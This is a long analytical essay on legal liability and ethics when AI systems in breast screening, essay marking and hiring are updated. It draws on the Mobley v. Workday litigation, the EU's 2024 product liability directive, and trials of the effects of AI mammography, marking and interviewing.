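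A few cases can't show how often this happens, and operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a show on her phone. But Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver and found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

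An experiment suggests that radiologists face a similar risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist's error was the same. An update that changes which images the software flags could therefore change how a jury sees a radiologist who reads them as before.

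### Tracing a harm to an update

To hold anyone accountable for an update, the affected person has to show which version of the system produced the result, who made the change, and that the old version would have given a different result in the same case.

Most errors a new version makes are not caused by the update. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara 1.7 and 2.1, the new version scored 159 cancers below the top score, but the old version had done the same for 124 of them. Only the other 35, or 22%, could be traced to the update. If the clinics had kept the old version, 81 other women with cancer would have gone without the top score. They would have had grounds to complain about the system, or about the decision not to update it.

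The company that made a change may also not be the one that used the result, or the one that holds the evidence.

| Change | Who makes it | Who can show its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Developer | Developer, if it kept the old version |
| New general-purpose model | The model's supplier | Developer, if the supplier still runs the old model |
| New threshold | Developer or deployer | Whoever stored the scores |
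| New scanner software | Equipment maker | A hospital that measured the same patients with both |

In every row, the affected person depends on records that somebody else decided whether to keep.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these problems in hiring is a lawsuit against Workday, a California company whose software employers use to receive and manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued in February 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. Some rejections came within an hour or outside business hours, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's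 AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Workday denies wrongdoing. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

#### Agency or agent

Mobley sued the developer rather than the employers who rejected him, so he had to show that discrimination law applied to a software company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. Her ruling shows how the problem of many hands can make a claim harder to plead. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was calling discriminatory.

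One of the theories in the new complaint was that Workday was an employment agency, which federal law covers directly. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Lin rejected this theory in July 2024 because nothing in the complaint showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

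Judge Lin accepted the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. Under that theory, a company that takes over part of an employer's traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates can be liable for how it does that work. She reasoned that, on Mobley's account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth." By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the oldest.

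This let Mobley continue with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, intentionally or not. The distinction between an agent and a spreadsheet also matters for updates. An employer knows when it changes a rule it set itself, but if the software's recommendations come from a model that the developer trains, only the developer may know when the model changes.

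The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. But it had never brought its own case over AI in hiring, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. For now, applicants who want a federal court to examine an AI hiring tool mostly have to bring their own lawsuits.

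#### The nationwide age claim

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age discrimination claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers everyone aged 40 or over who has applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and was "denied employment recommendations." Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday automatically rejected them.

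One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match as strong, good, fair or low. A low label could count as a denied recommendation. Judge Lin left the parties to work out whether any label below "strong" would also count.

The order's only effect was that the other members of the group would receive a notice, and it did not find that the tools are biased. At this stage a plaintiff need only plausibly allege that the members are in a similar position. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform in the period, so the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin answered that this figure ignored the limits in her definition of the group, and that alleging discrimination against many people is no reason to keep them uninformed. More than 15,000 people eventually joined the suit.

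She also held that members could seek a change in Workday's practices even if they were not qualified for the jobs, because their alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Each member may later have to show more to get money.

#### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Judge Lin dismissed some newer claims under California law but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing read the order and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed little, though some news reports treated it as a turning point.

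The ruling of June 22 matters more for accountability. Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an employer's agent is answerable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California, so they can use the state's law even for jobs elsewhere. If that reasoning survives, a developer whose update introduces a bias could be liable for the update itself, without an applicant having to prove that each employer did wrong. Lin struck out another theory, that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

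In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can bring them, so the age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to AI.

On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests, a ruling that may prove the most important one for anyone trying to trace a harm to a version of a system. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had chosen it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could mention publicly that it tests for bias without losing this protection.

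Without the privilege, companies might test less, because every result could be used against them. But the privilege also lets a developer cite its testing as reassurance while the people suing it never learn what the tests found or which version they covered.

Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand it from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

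#### One policy since September 2020?

The whole age claim depends on Judge Lin's view that the applicants faced a "unified policy," the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. If they did, the court could use a single set of statistics to decide the case for all of them. But any software in use for more than six years has probably changed.

Judge Lin's order mostly considers differences between employers, not between versions. Workday had pointed out that employers choose which features to turn on and that the effects may vary between employers. She compared this with a national company accused of promoting too few women. If all the company's regions follow one policy, plaintiffs can rely on the national figures even if some regions show no gap. She added that Workday could later present evidence that its AI "does not operate in a unified way."

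The first big change came up within weeks, when Workday argued that the tools of HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024, were a separate product on a separate platform. In her *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025), Judge Lin still included the people HiredScore had scored. She left the differences between the algorithms to the next stage, according to PPC Land.

The case reached that stage in September 2026, when the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, that each customer configures them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored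 them. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The comparison with regional offices partly supports the plaintiffs, because a developer that sends the same update to every customer runs a more uniform practice than a company with dozens of regional managers. But a new model may amount to a new policy, whereas regional offices can all follow one policy at the same time. Combining results from different versions can also produce misleading statistics, as in this invented example.

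| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| First version, recommends 20% | 800 of 4,000 | 1,200 of 6,000 |
| Second version, recommends 50% | 3,000 of 6,000 | 2,000 of 4,000 |
| Both versions | 3,800 of 10,000 (38%) | 3,200 of 10,000 (32%) |

Each version recommends older and younger applicants at the same rate. Yet the combined figures show a gap, because a larger share of the older applicants happened to apply while the stricter version was running. Combining the figures can also hide a biased version behind an average that looks fair. Comparing the age groups within each version before combining the results avoids both problems, but it requires records of which version scored each application.

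On the public record, it looks hard to prove that a single policy covered every feature since 2020, particularly for tools that another company built. Smaller groups of applicants, one for each product or major version, look more realistic. The plaintiffs might also show that successive versions shared a flaw. They allege, for example, that the tools learned from employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. If the court instead decided that any update ends a policy, a developer could protect itself from group lawsuits by updating often, and few applicants could afford to sue alone over one version.

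#### The employers' share

The employers are not defendants in Mobley's case, but they can't assume the developer alone will be held responsible. Under US discrimination law, an employer generally answers for its selection methods, including those it buys. The notice duties in Connecticut's law start in October 2027, but another provision has applied since October 1, 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, that provision bars employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on AI. Colorado's new law provides for dividing fault between developer and deployer.

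Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advise employers to check their contract terms on audits and on who pays if someone sues. A contract signed in 2024 may describe a version of the product that has since been replaced, so an employer would need terms that also cover later versions.

### Clinician, hospital and manufacturer

In medicine an injured patient has three possible defendants, and an update affects the case against each of them differently.

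| Defendant | What the patient must usually show | How an update matters |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Care below that of a reasonably competent colleague | The clinician may not have known that the software had changed |
| Hospital | Staff negligence, or carelessness in choosing and running equipment | The hospital may have installed a version without checking its threshold |
| Manufacturer | A defective product or an inadequate warning | The defect or the missing warning may concern only one version |

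After an update, Transpara might no longer give a woman's cancer its top score, so one radiologist would read her mammogram instead of two. If that radiologist missed the tumor, the woman's claim against them would depend on whether a competent colleague would have seen it on the image. The software's score would be only part of the evidence.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out that this standard rewards doctors for doing what other doctors do. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms the patient risks a lawsuit, while one who ignores good but unusual advice usually doesn't. Doctors are therefore legally safest if they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Using it this way protects patients from bad updates but denies them much of the benefit of good ones.

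The hospital may be easier to sue. If the manufacturer had warned that the new version needed a new threshold and the hospital kept the old one, the hospital's carelessness caused the harm. If nobody warned the hospital, the claim against the manufacturer is stronger. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. If the hospital's computer department received an update notice but never passed it on, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer could all blame each other.

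The manufacturer has a good defense against the claim that the new version was defective. In the Norwegian data, far more screen-detected cancers gained the top score with version 2.1 than lost it. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. The old version would have helped this woman but failed more of the other women with cancer. She might argue that the manufacturer could have trained the new version to keep more of the old one's correct results, but she would need an expert to show that this was possible without losing those gains.

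Some US manufacturers have a further defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most AI software uses, generally don't get this protection.

There is little relevant case law. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) found 51 US decisions on injuries involving software, mostly about older kinds of program. Patients often struggled to show exactly what was wrong with the software.

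### The new European rules on software updates

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law, partly to address updates. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. As before, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

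The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. This was uncertain under the old law of 1985, which let manufacturers escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Under the directive, they can't use this defense if the defect comes from a software update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes updates that another company supplies with the manufacturer's consent. A developer that builds a new general-purpose model into its diagnostic tool therefore can't blame the change entirely on the model's supplier.

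A hospital could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. This could apply to a hospital that retrains its own copy of a diagnostic system. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, indicate that a manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied. A hospital that holds back updates to test them would therefore need to treat safety fixes separately.

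Courts cannot find a product defective merely because a better version exists, so a woman whose cancer the old version missed can't win just by showing that the new one would have flagged it. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption could help when the manufacturer has deleted the old version, but it is unclear how courts will treat a company that broke no rule by deleting the evidence.

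The start date makes it unclear which law covers some products. If a hospital bought software in 2025 and the manufacturer updates it in 2027, the new rules probably apply only if the update is a substantial modification, which counts as putting a new product on the market. Software with smaller updates would stay under the old law. Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, patients in a country that misses the deadline would also have to rely on the old national law until its parliament acts.

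The directive does almost nothing for students and job applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Under its recitals, financial loss or discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Losses that nobody has to make good

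An update can clearly harm somebody and still leave no one liable, and the loss then stays with the person who suffered it. If the usual 20% to 30% of interval cancers were detectable sooner, a clinic using the new version might have delayed five to seven diagnoses among the 24 Norwegian cases that lost the top score. But a woman with no visible sign on her own mammogram could not show that she was probably one of them.

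Courts disagree about whether to compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's error had reduced a patient's estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Britain's highest court refused compensation, by three votes to two, because the patient would probably have died within ten years even without the error. Many US states let patients claim for the lost chance itself.

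Sweden's Patient Injury Act requires health care providers to carry insurance that compensates patients for avoidable injuries without proof that anyone was negligent. For a missed diagnosis, the insurer considers whether an experienced specialist would have recognized the signs. A patient whose tumor was visible could therefore be paid regardless of which version of the AI system the clinic used or who had changed it, but a patient whose tumor nobody could have seen would get nothing.

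Hiring has no comparable scheme, and one would be difficult to design. If an update unfairly pushes 50 people out of a shortlist for one job, at most one of them would have got the job, and nobody knows which. Paying each a fiftieth of a salary would compensate 49 people too much and one far too little. Considering all of them for the next vacancy would be cheaper and closer to what they lost, which was a chance at a job.

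For students and applicants, the most practical arrangement is for the deployer to answer for the harm first and then recover what it can from the developer. The affected person has dealt only with the school or employer, which chose the product and decided how far to rely on it. A large hospital group or retailer can negotiate a contract that makes the developer share the cost. A small school usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, so if an update harms a student, the school would have to pay from its own budget or leave the student to bear the loss.

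## The arguments for waiting and for adopting now

Because some people harmed by an update will never get compensation, a cautious hospital, school or employer might decide not to use AI on anyone until regulators and appeals catch up. But waiting also harms people if the system would have done better than current practice.

### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting has three premises and a conclusion:

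1. An organization may use a system on people only if someone independent has checked it and the people it harms can get redress in time.
2. Nobody independent has checked the version now in use.
3. The people that version harms can't get redress in time.
4. So the organization may not use it yet.

The conclusion follows if either the check or the redress is missing. To reject it, a critic has to show that both exist, or that responsible use doesn't require both.

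The reason for requiring checks and redress is that patients, students and applicants don't choose the product, and the developer who vouches for it profits from selling it. Checks make serious errors less likely, and redress helps people harmed by the errors that still occur.

Oversight and redress vary between systems. No independent body checks most products that mark students' work or rank job applicants before they are sold, and the annual bias audit New York City requires for hiring tools may cover an older version than the one in use. Students can often get a wrong mark corrected, because a teacher can mark the essay again. But a rejected applicant who challenges the decision rarely gets an answer before the employer fills the job.

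#### People are often unchecked too

Nobody independently checks most teachers and recruiters either. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites research on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between two people's marks for the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the course.

Recruiters are inconsistent as well. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded job interviews. The recruiters' scores drifted over the day. Their scores for an applicant's first answer also correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, which suggests first impressions carried over. For the AI tool, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56.

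A defender of waiting can answer that different people make different errors. If one recruiter underrates an applicant, the next may not, but a product that scores her too low will do so at every employer that uses it. Switching products may not help either. Corsi and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent.

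The objection also depends on testing, because nobody can know that a version of an AI system is as good as a teacher without comparing the two. But it does show that the right standard for judging the system is current practice, including its errors.

#### Medicine meets part of the requirement

Regulators review diagnostic software before sale, and under a change control plan the FDA also reviews the procedure for later updates. So the claim that nobody has checked the product is only partly true in medicine. Getting redress is harder, because a woman may not learn for two years that the software missed her cancer.

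Taken literally, the first premise would therefore rule out even software that regulators have reviewed and a large trial has tested. It would also rule out ordinary screening, because a woman has to wait just as long when two radiologists miss her cancer without AI. A more reasonable requirement is that a new system leave people with redress at least as good as they had before. Mammography software can meet this requirement because the clinic keeps the images and a radiologist can review them later.

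#### Other safeguards might do the same job

A school could test each version itself or have a teacher confirm every mark. The lack of a regulator is not a good reason by itself to reject these safeguards, but they have to catch errors in practice.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a year-long trial of AI marking in UK colleges and universities, to which Jisc provides technology services. Jisc required a person to oversee all AI marking, but found a risk that the AI's feedback would steer markers' judgment, or that they would glance at the essay and click "next". Jisc says this is partly rational, since careful checking uses up the time the AI was meant to save. One approach that worked was for teachers to read the essay and make notes before seeing the AI's feedback. But Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’,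 trial finds* (2026) reports that AI marking with proper oversight may save academics no time in the long run.

So other safeguards can replace a regulator's check, but the deployer should have to show that they work.

#### Waiting can keep a worse version in use

Refusing the CAD4TB update would have led to many more unnecessary tuberculosis tests in Dhaka. The evaluation of the old version also becomes less relevant as patients and equipment change, so the argument for waiting eventually applies to that version too.

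A defender of waiting can reply that a hospital can still accept updates once they have been reviewed. If a developer releases three versions a year and each review takes five months, the hospital can always use a reviewed version that is one or two releases behind the newest. This is a good reply for medicine, but it fails for most schools and employers because nobody reviews the products they use, so they would wait indefinitely.

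### The argument for adopting now

Supporters of adoption can argue as follows:

1. An organization should choose whatever it expects to be best overall for the people it serves.
2. The system will probably do better than current practice, even though nobody has reviewed the latest version.
3. Each month of delay denies some people that benefit.
4. Waiting won't remove the remaining doubts, because some faults appear only in use and a newer version will arrive before anyone finishes studying this one.
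5. So the organization should adopt the system now and correct problems as they appear.

The eAA, an association for digital assessment, similarly considers human oversight essential in exams but not "a reason to avoid innovation."

#### What the Swedish trial found

The best evidence of benefit comes from the MASAI breast screening trial. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and the sensitivity and specificity are from Gommers and colleagues.

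| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out a 20% increase, but the 12% reduction could be chance (p = 0.41). The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031).

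Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. So, apart from chance, the other 65 were either tumors that doctors would have found later without AI, perhaps at the next screening, or tumors that would never have caused illness. Finding the second kind harms women, because they get treatment they didn't need.

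If the results hold elsewhere, a program that screens 100,000 women without AI would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening than one that uses AI, and might have about 20 more interval cancers. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce. Delaying adoption would forgo these substantial benefits, though the trial hasn't shown that AI saves lives.

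#### What a trial of one version proves about the next

Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial tested Transpara 1.7.0. It enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its full results came out in January 2026. By then, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for about 13 months. Trials this long would finish too late to evaluate each version before the next one was available.

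MASAI tested a whole screening procedure, not just the software. Its results should carry over to a new version of the software if that version ranks cancers at least as well, the threshold sends about as many women to a second reader, and radiologists respond to the marks in much the same way.

The Norwegian comparison of versions 1.7 and 2.1 supports the first two, since the newer version ranked cancers better and only slightly increased the number of healthy women given the top score. It can't show how radiologists would respond, because they read those mammograms without AI.

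The trial is therefore good evidence for version 2.1, but much weaker evidence for a version that nobody has compared with an earlier one. It also covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends using tested tools and monitoring them continuously, according to ecancer.

#### Experiments in hiring

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to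 be working there after 30 days. About 80% of applicants given a choice picked the AI.

About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested interviewing software from the company micro1, where two of the four authors work. In one experiment, some recruiters saw a report on each applicant's AI interview and others saw only résumés and a résumé score. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the finalists. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of the others.

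A second experiment made the AI interview a required step in a real application process. The finalists' pass rate was 20 percentage points higher, but the estimate is so imprecise that the gain could be due to chance. About 75% of the applicants invited to the 30- to 40-minute interview didn't complete it. For every 1,000 applicants invited, the 250 who did would together spend roughly 145 hours on it, and most wouldn't get the job. Aka and colleagues conclude that AI interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to applicants.

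Avery and colleagues found that recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued their applications by 53%, compared with 20% for live online interviews. Women were more likely than men to drop out of the recorded interviews. But among those who completed them, men made up 48% of the AI tool's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'. The AI's scores were also better than the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new job a year later, though that measure counts jobs with any employer and doesn't show how well people performed in them.

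Knowing that AI will judge them can deter people from applying. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found that using a language model to evaluate applicants lowered application rates, especially among women, even when a person was also involved. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the employer.

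Interviewing software can clearly help employers choose whom to hire. The evidence for this supports résumé rankers less strongly, because they collect no new information about applicants. None of the field experiments compared one version of a product with its successor.

#### Experiments in marking

The most favorable evidence concerns feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 economics students at a US university. Teaching assistants wrote comments on draft essays either alone or with AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or ignore. Students whose assistants had AI suggestions revised their essays better, by enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile, but they did no better on a later test of what they had learned.

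AI may also be good at comparing pieces of writing. After its own trial, No More Marking, which provides this kind of assessment, called AI "very good" at judging pupils' writing, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*.

Giving marks is harder for AI. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities in March 2026. The correlation between the best model's marks and human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge but only 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.46 at Nottingham. The models bunched their marks in the middle. On average, they marked work that people had given below 50 almost 12 points higher than people did, and first-class work (70 or above) 12 points lower.

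No model or set of instructions worked best everywhere, and giving one model the university's full marking criteria made it less accurate. *AI in university assessment*, ai@cam's summary of the project, advises against using current systems for formal marks and recommends that each university test them on its own students' work. Many students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work.

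A school can't assume that newer models will do better, though they may. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exams regulator, warns that it is hard to predict how AI will perform on a new task.

A school also needs to measure both agreement with an expert marker and consistency between runs, which *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) treats as distinct. The models in Corsi and colleagues' repeat tests were highly consistent, so regrading an essay at a student's request would mostly have repeated the same errors.

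#### Learning from use

Some effects appear only in real use. It took field experiments to find out how many applicants abandon an AI interview. Jisc learned from participants in its trial, through discussions and feedback forms, that AI feedback can steer a marker's judgment.

But an organization learns only if it records what happens and has something to compare it with. An employer that simply switches on a ranking tool has no comparison. The Swedish researchers had one because they used AI for half the women and ordinary screening for the other half. Uncertainty about a system is therefore a better argument for a controlled trial than for general adoption. A hospital can also learn a lot by running a new version without letting it affect anyone, which is how the London hospitals discovered that their threshold was out of date.

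### Who bears the risk

The argument for adoption relies on adding up benefits and harms across everyone. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that this method lets a large enough gain for one person justify any loss to another, and that it treats taking a risk oneself as morally the same as imposing it on someone else.

An alternative is to give each person a right not to have others impose risks on them. Almost everything people do, including driving to work, puts someone at risk, so this right would forbid nearly all of it. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the problem of paralysis in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*.

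*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid the paralysis that would follow if every imposed risk violated a right. One is to count only risks above some threshold as violations, but then someone has to justify the threshold. The other is to allow the risk and compensate anyone it harms. Compensation would be hard to apply in hiring, where nobody can tell whom to compensate.

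Another test is whether the organization could justify the risk to each person affected. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether to judge this before or after the outcome is known. In the Norwegian data, the Transpara update moved 81 women's cancers up to the top score and 35 down from it. Before screening, a woman doesn't know which group she would be in, so the update improves her chances and she has good reason to accept it. Afterwards, that is little comfort to the 35. But judging only by outcomes would rule out almost any medical treatment, since nearly all harm somebody.

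Judging in advance works less well for marking. If a model marks the best essays 12 points too low, a strong student can predict that she will lose. The school can't tell her that the system improves her chances, even if it improves the average student's. In hiring, the number of jobs is usually fixed, so an update that helps one applicant hurts another. The employer can gain from a better choice even if the applicants as a group gain nothing.

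| | Who gains most | Can the person refuse? | Can the organization undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Patients, and clinics short of radiologists | Yes, but often only by missing screening | A second reading can help, but lost time may matter |
| Marking | Schools that save staff time, and students if feedback improves | Rarely | Usually, if someone re-marks the work in time |
| Hiring | Employers | Yes, by giving up the job | Rarely, once someone else has the job |

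An applicant can refuse an AI interview by abandoning it, but then loses any chance at the job. Consent given under that condition is weak, especially if most employers in the field use similar software.

### What precaution recommends

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this version, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. The declaration concerns the environment, but people often apply the principle to new technologies.

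Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because doing nothing is risky too. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for example, the women who had ordinary screening had 93 interval cancers, so a hospital that rejects AI to avoid missed cancers will still miss some.

Precaution is more useful when the alternative is safer and a mistake would affect many people at once. Ofqual (2024), England's exams regulator, published its AI policy in April 2024 and updated it in July 2026. In an earlier version, it wrote that it had adopted "a precautionary principle" to guard against inappropriate use in the most critical processes. Jisc notes that Ofqual doesn't allow AI to determine marks by itself. This seems sensible, since exam boards already have human examiners and one faulty model could mis-mark a whole year group.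 The same caution would make less sense for AI comments on a student's draft, which the student can ignore.

### Three decisions

#### A hospital with a better version that nobody has reviewed

A hospital uses an approved version of its mammography software, and the developer has a newer version that did better in the developer's own tests. If the change needs a new authorization, the developer can't sell the new version yet, so the hospital has no decision to make. But if the developer has decided the change is too small to need one, the hospital must choose whether to adopt the new version now or wait.

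The hospital screens 50,000 women a year and could get an independent evaluation in 151 days, the median length of an FDA review under the common route. In that time, it would screen about 21,000 women. At the Norwegian rate, about 165 of them would have a cancer that doctors found at screening or within the next two years. If the update had the same effects as Transpara's, about 14 of those cancers would gain the top score and six would lose it. The net gain of eight overstates the benefit, because radiologists would find many of those cancers anyway.

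Going without AI for the same period would do much more harm. If the Swedish results applied, radiologists would find about 29 fewer cancers at screening. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to use a tested version but little reason to rush to the latest one. It should wait for the evaluation unless the approved version has developed a serious fault.

Once the new version passes, the hospital can switch to it on any day. A woman screened in March is no worse off if the hospital switches to better software in April.

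#### A school with a new marking model in January

A school's supplier offers a new marking model halfway through the year, and in tests on the school's own essays, its marks are closer to teachers' marks than the current model's are. Unlike mammograms, marks are used to compare people, so the date of the switch matters.

Suppose the old model marks the best essays 12 points too low and the new one marks them 4 points too low. If two students write equally good top essays for the same assignment, but one submits before the switch and the other after, their marks will differ by 8 points. The switch makes marks more accurate on average, but it is unfair to the student who submitted first.

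The school can't easily convert old marks into new ones. Corsi and colleagues found that adding 3.9 points to all of one model's marks made them more accurate, but stretching the marks to restore their natural spread increased the average error. The work a model has already marked in the same session can also affect its next mark, according to *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026).

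The school should keep the old model for marks until the summer, with teachers checking the best and worst essays. It could use the new one for feedback on drafts straight away. If the supplier switches off the old model in February, teachers could mark the remaining work themselves, or the school could re-mark the whole year's essays with the new model and promise that no student's earlier marks will go down.

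#### An employer whose software changes during recruitment

An employer receives 600 applications for one job and plans to read the top 50. After 400 people have applied, the software company installs an update that scores résumés 5 points higher on average, and nobody tells the employer.

Suppose the two groups of applicants are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last 200 applicants would get about 17 of the 50 places without the extra 5 points and about 28 with them. The extra points would lower an early applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist from 8.3% to 5.6%.

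Waiting for a review won't help this employer, because nobody is reviewing either version. The employer also has no evidence that the new version chooses better workers. But it can treat the applicants alike by having one version score all 600 before a recruiter opens the list. That takes little time and, unlike the hospital's or the school's decision, doesn't depend on which version is better. If it can't run either version on every application, recruiters should read the applications without the scores.

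Equal treatment doesn't make the ranking accurate, so the employer still needs a reason to believe the tool works. And if the employer has already rejected some of the first 400 applicants, it would have to reopen their applications before rescoring could help them.

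## Safeguards that do not depend on a regulator's speed
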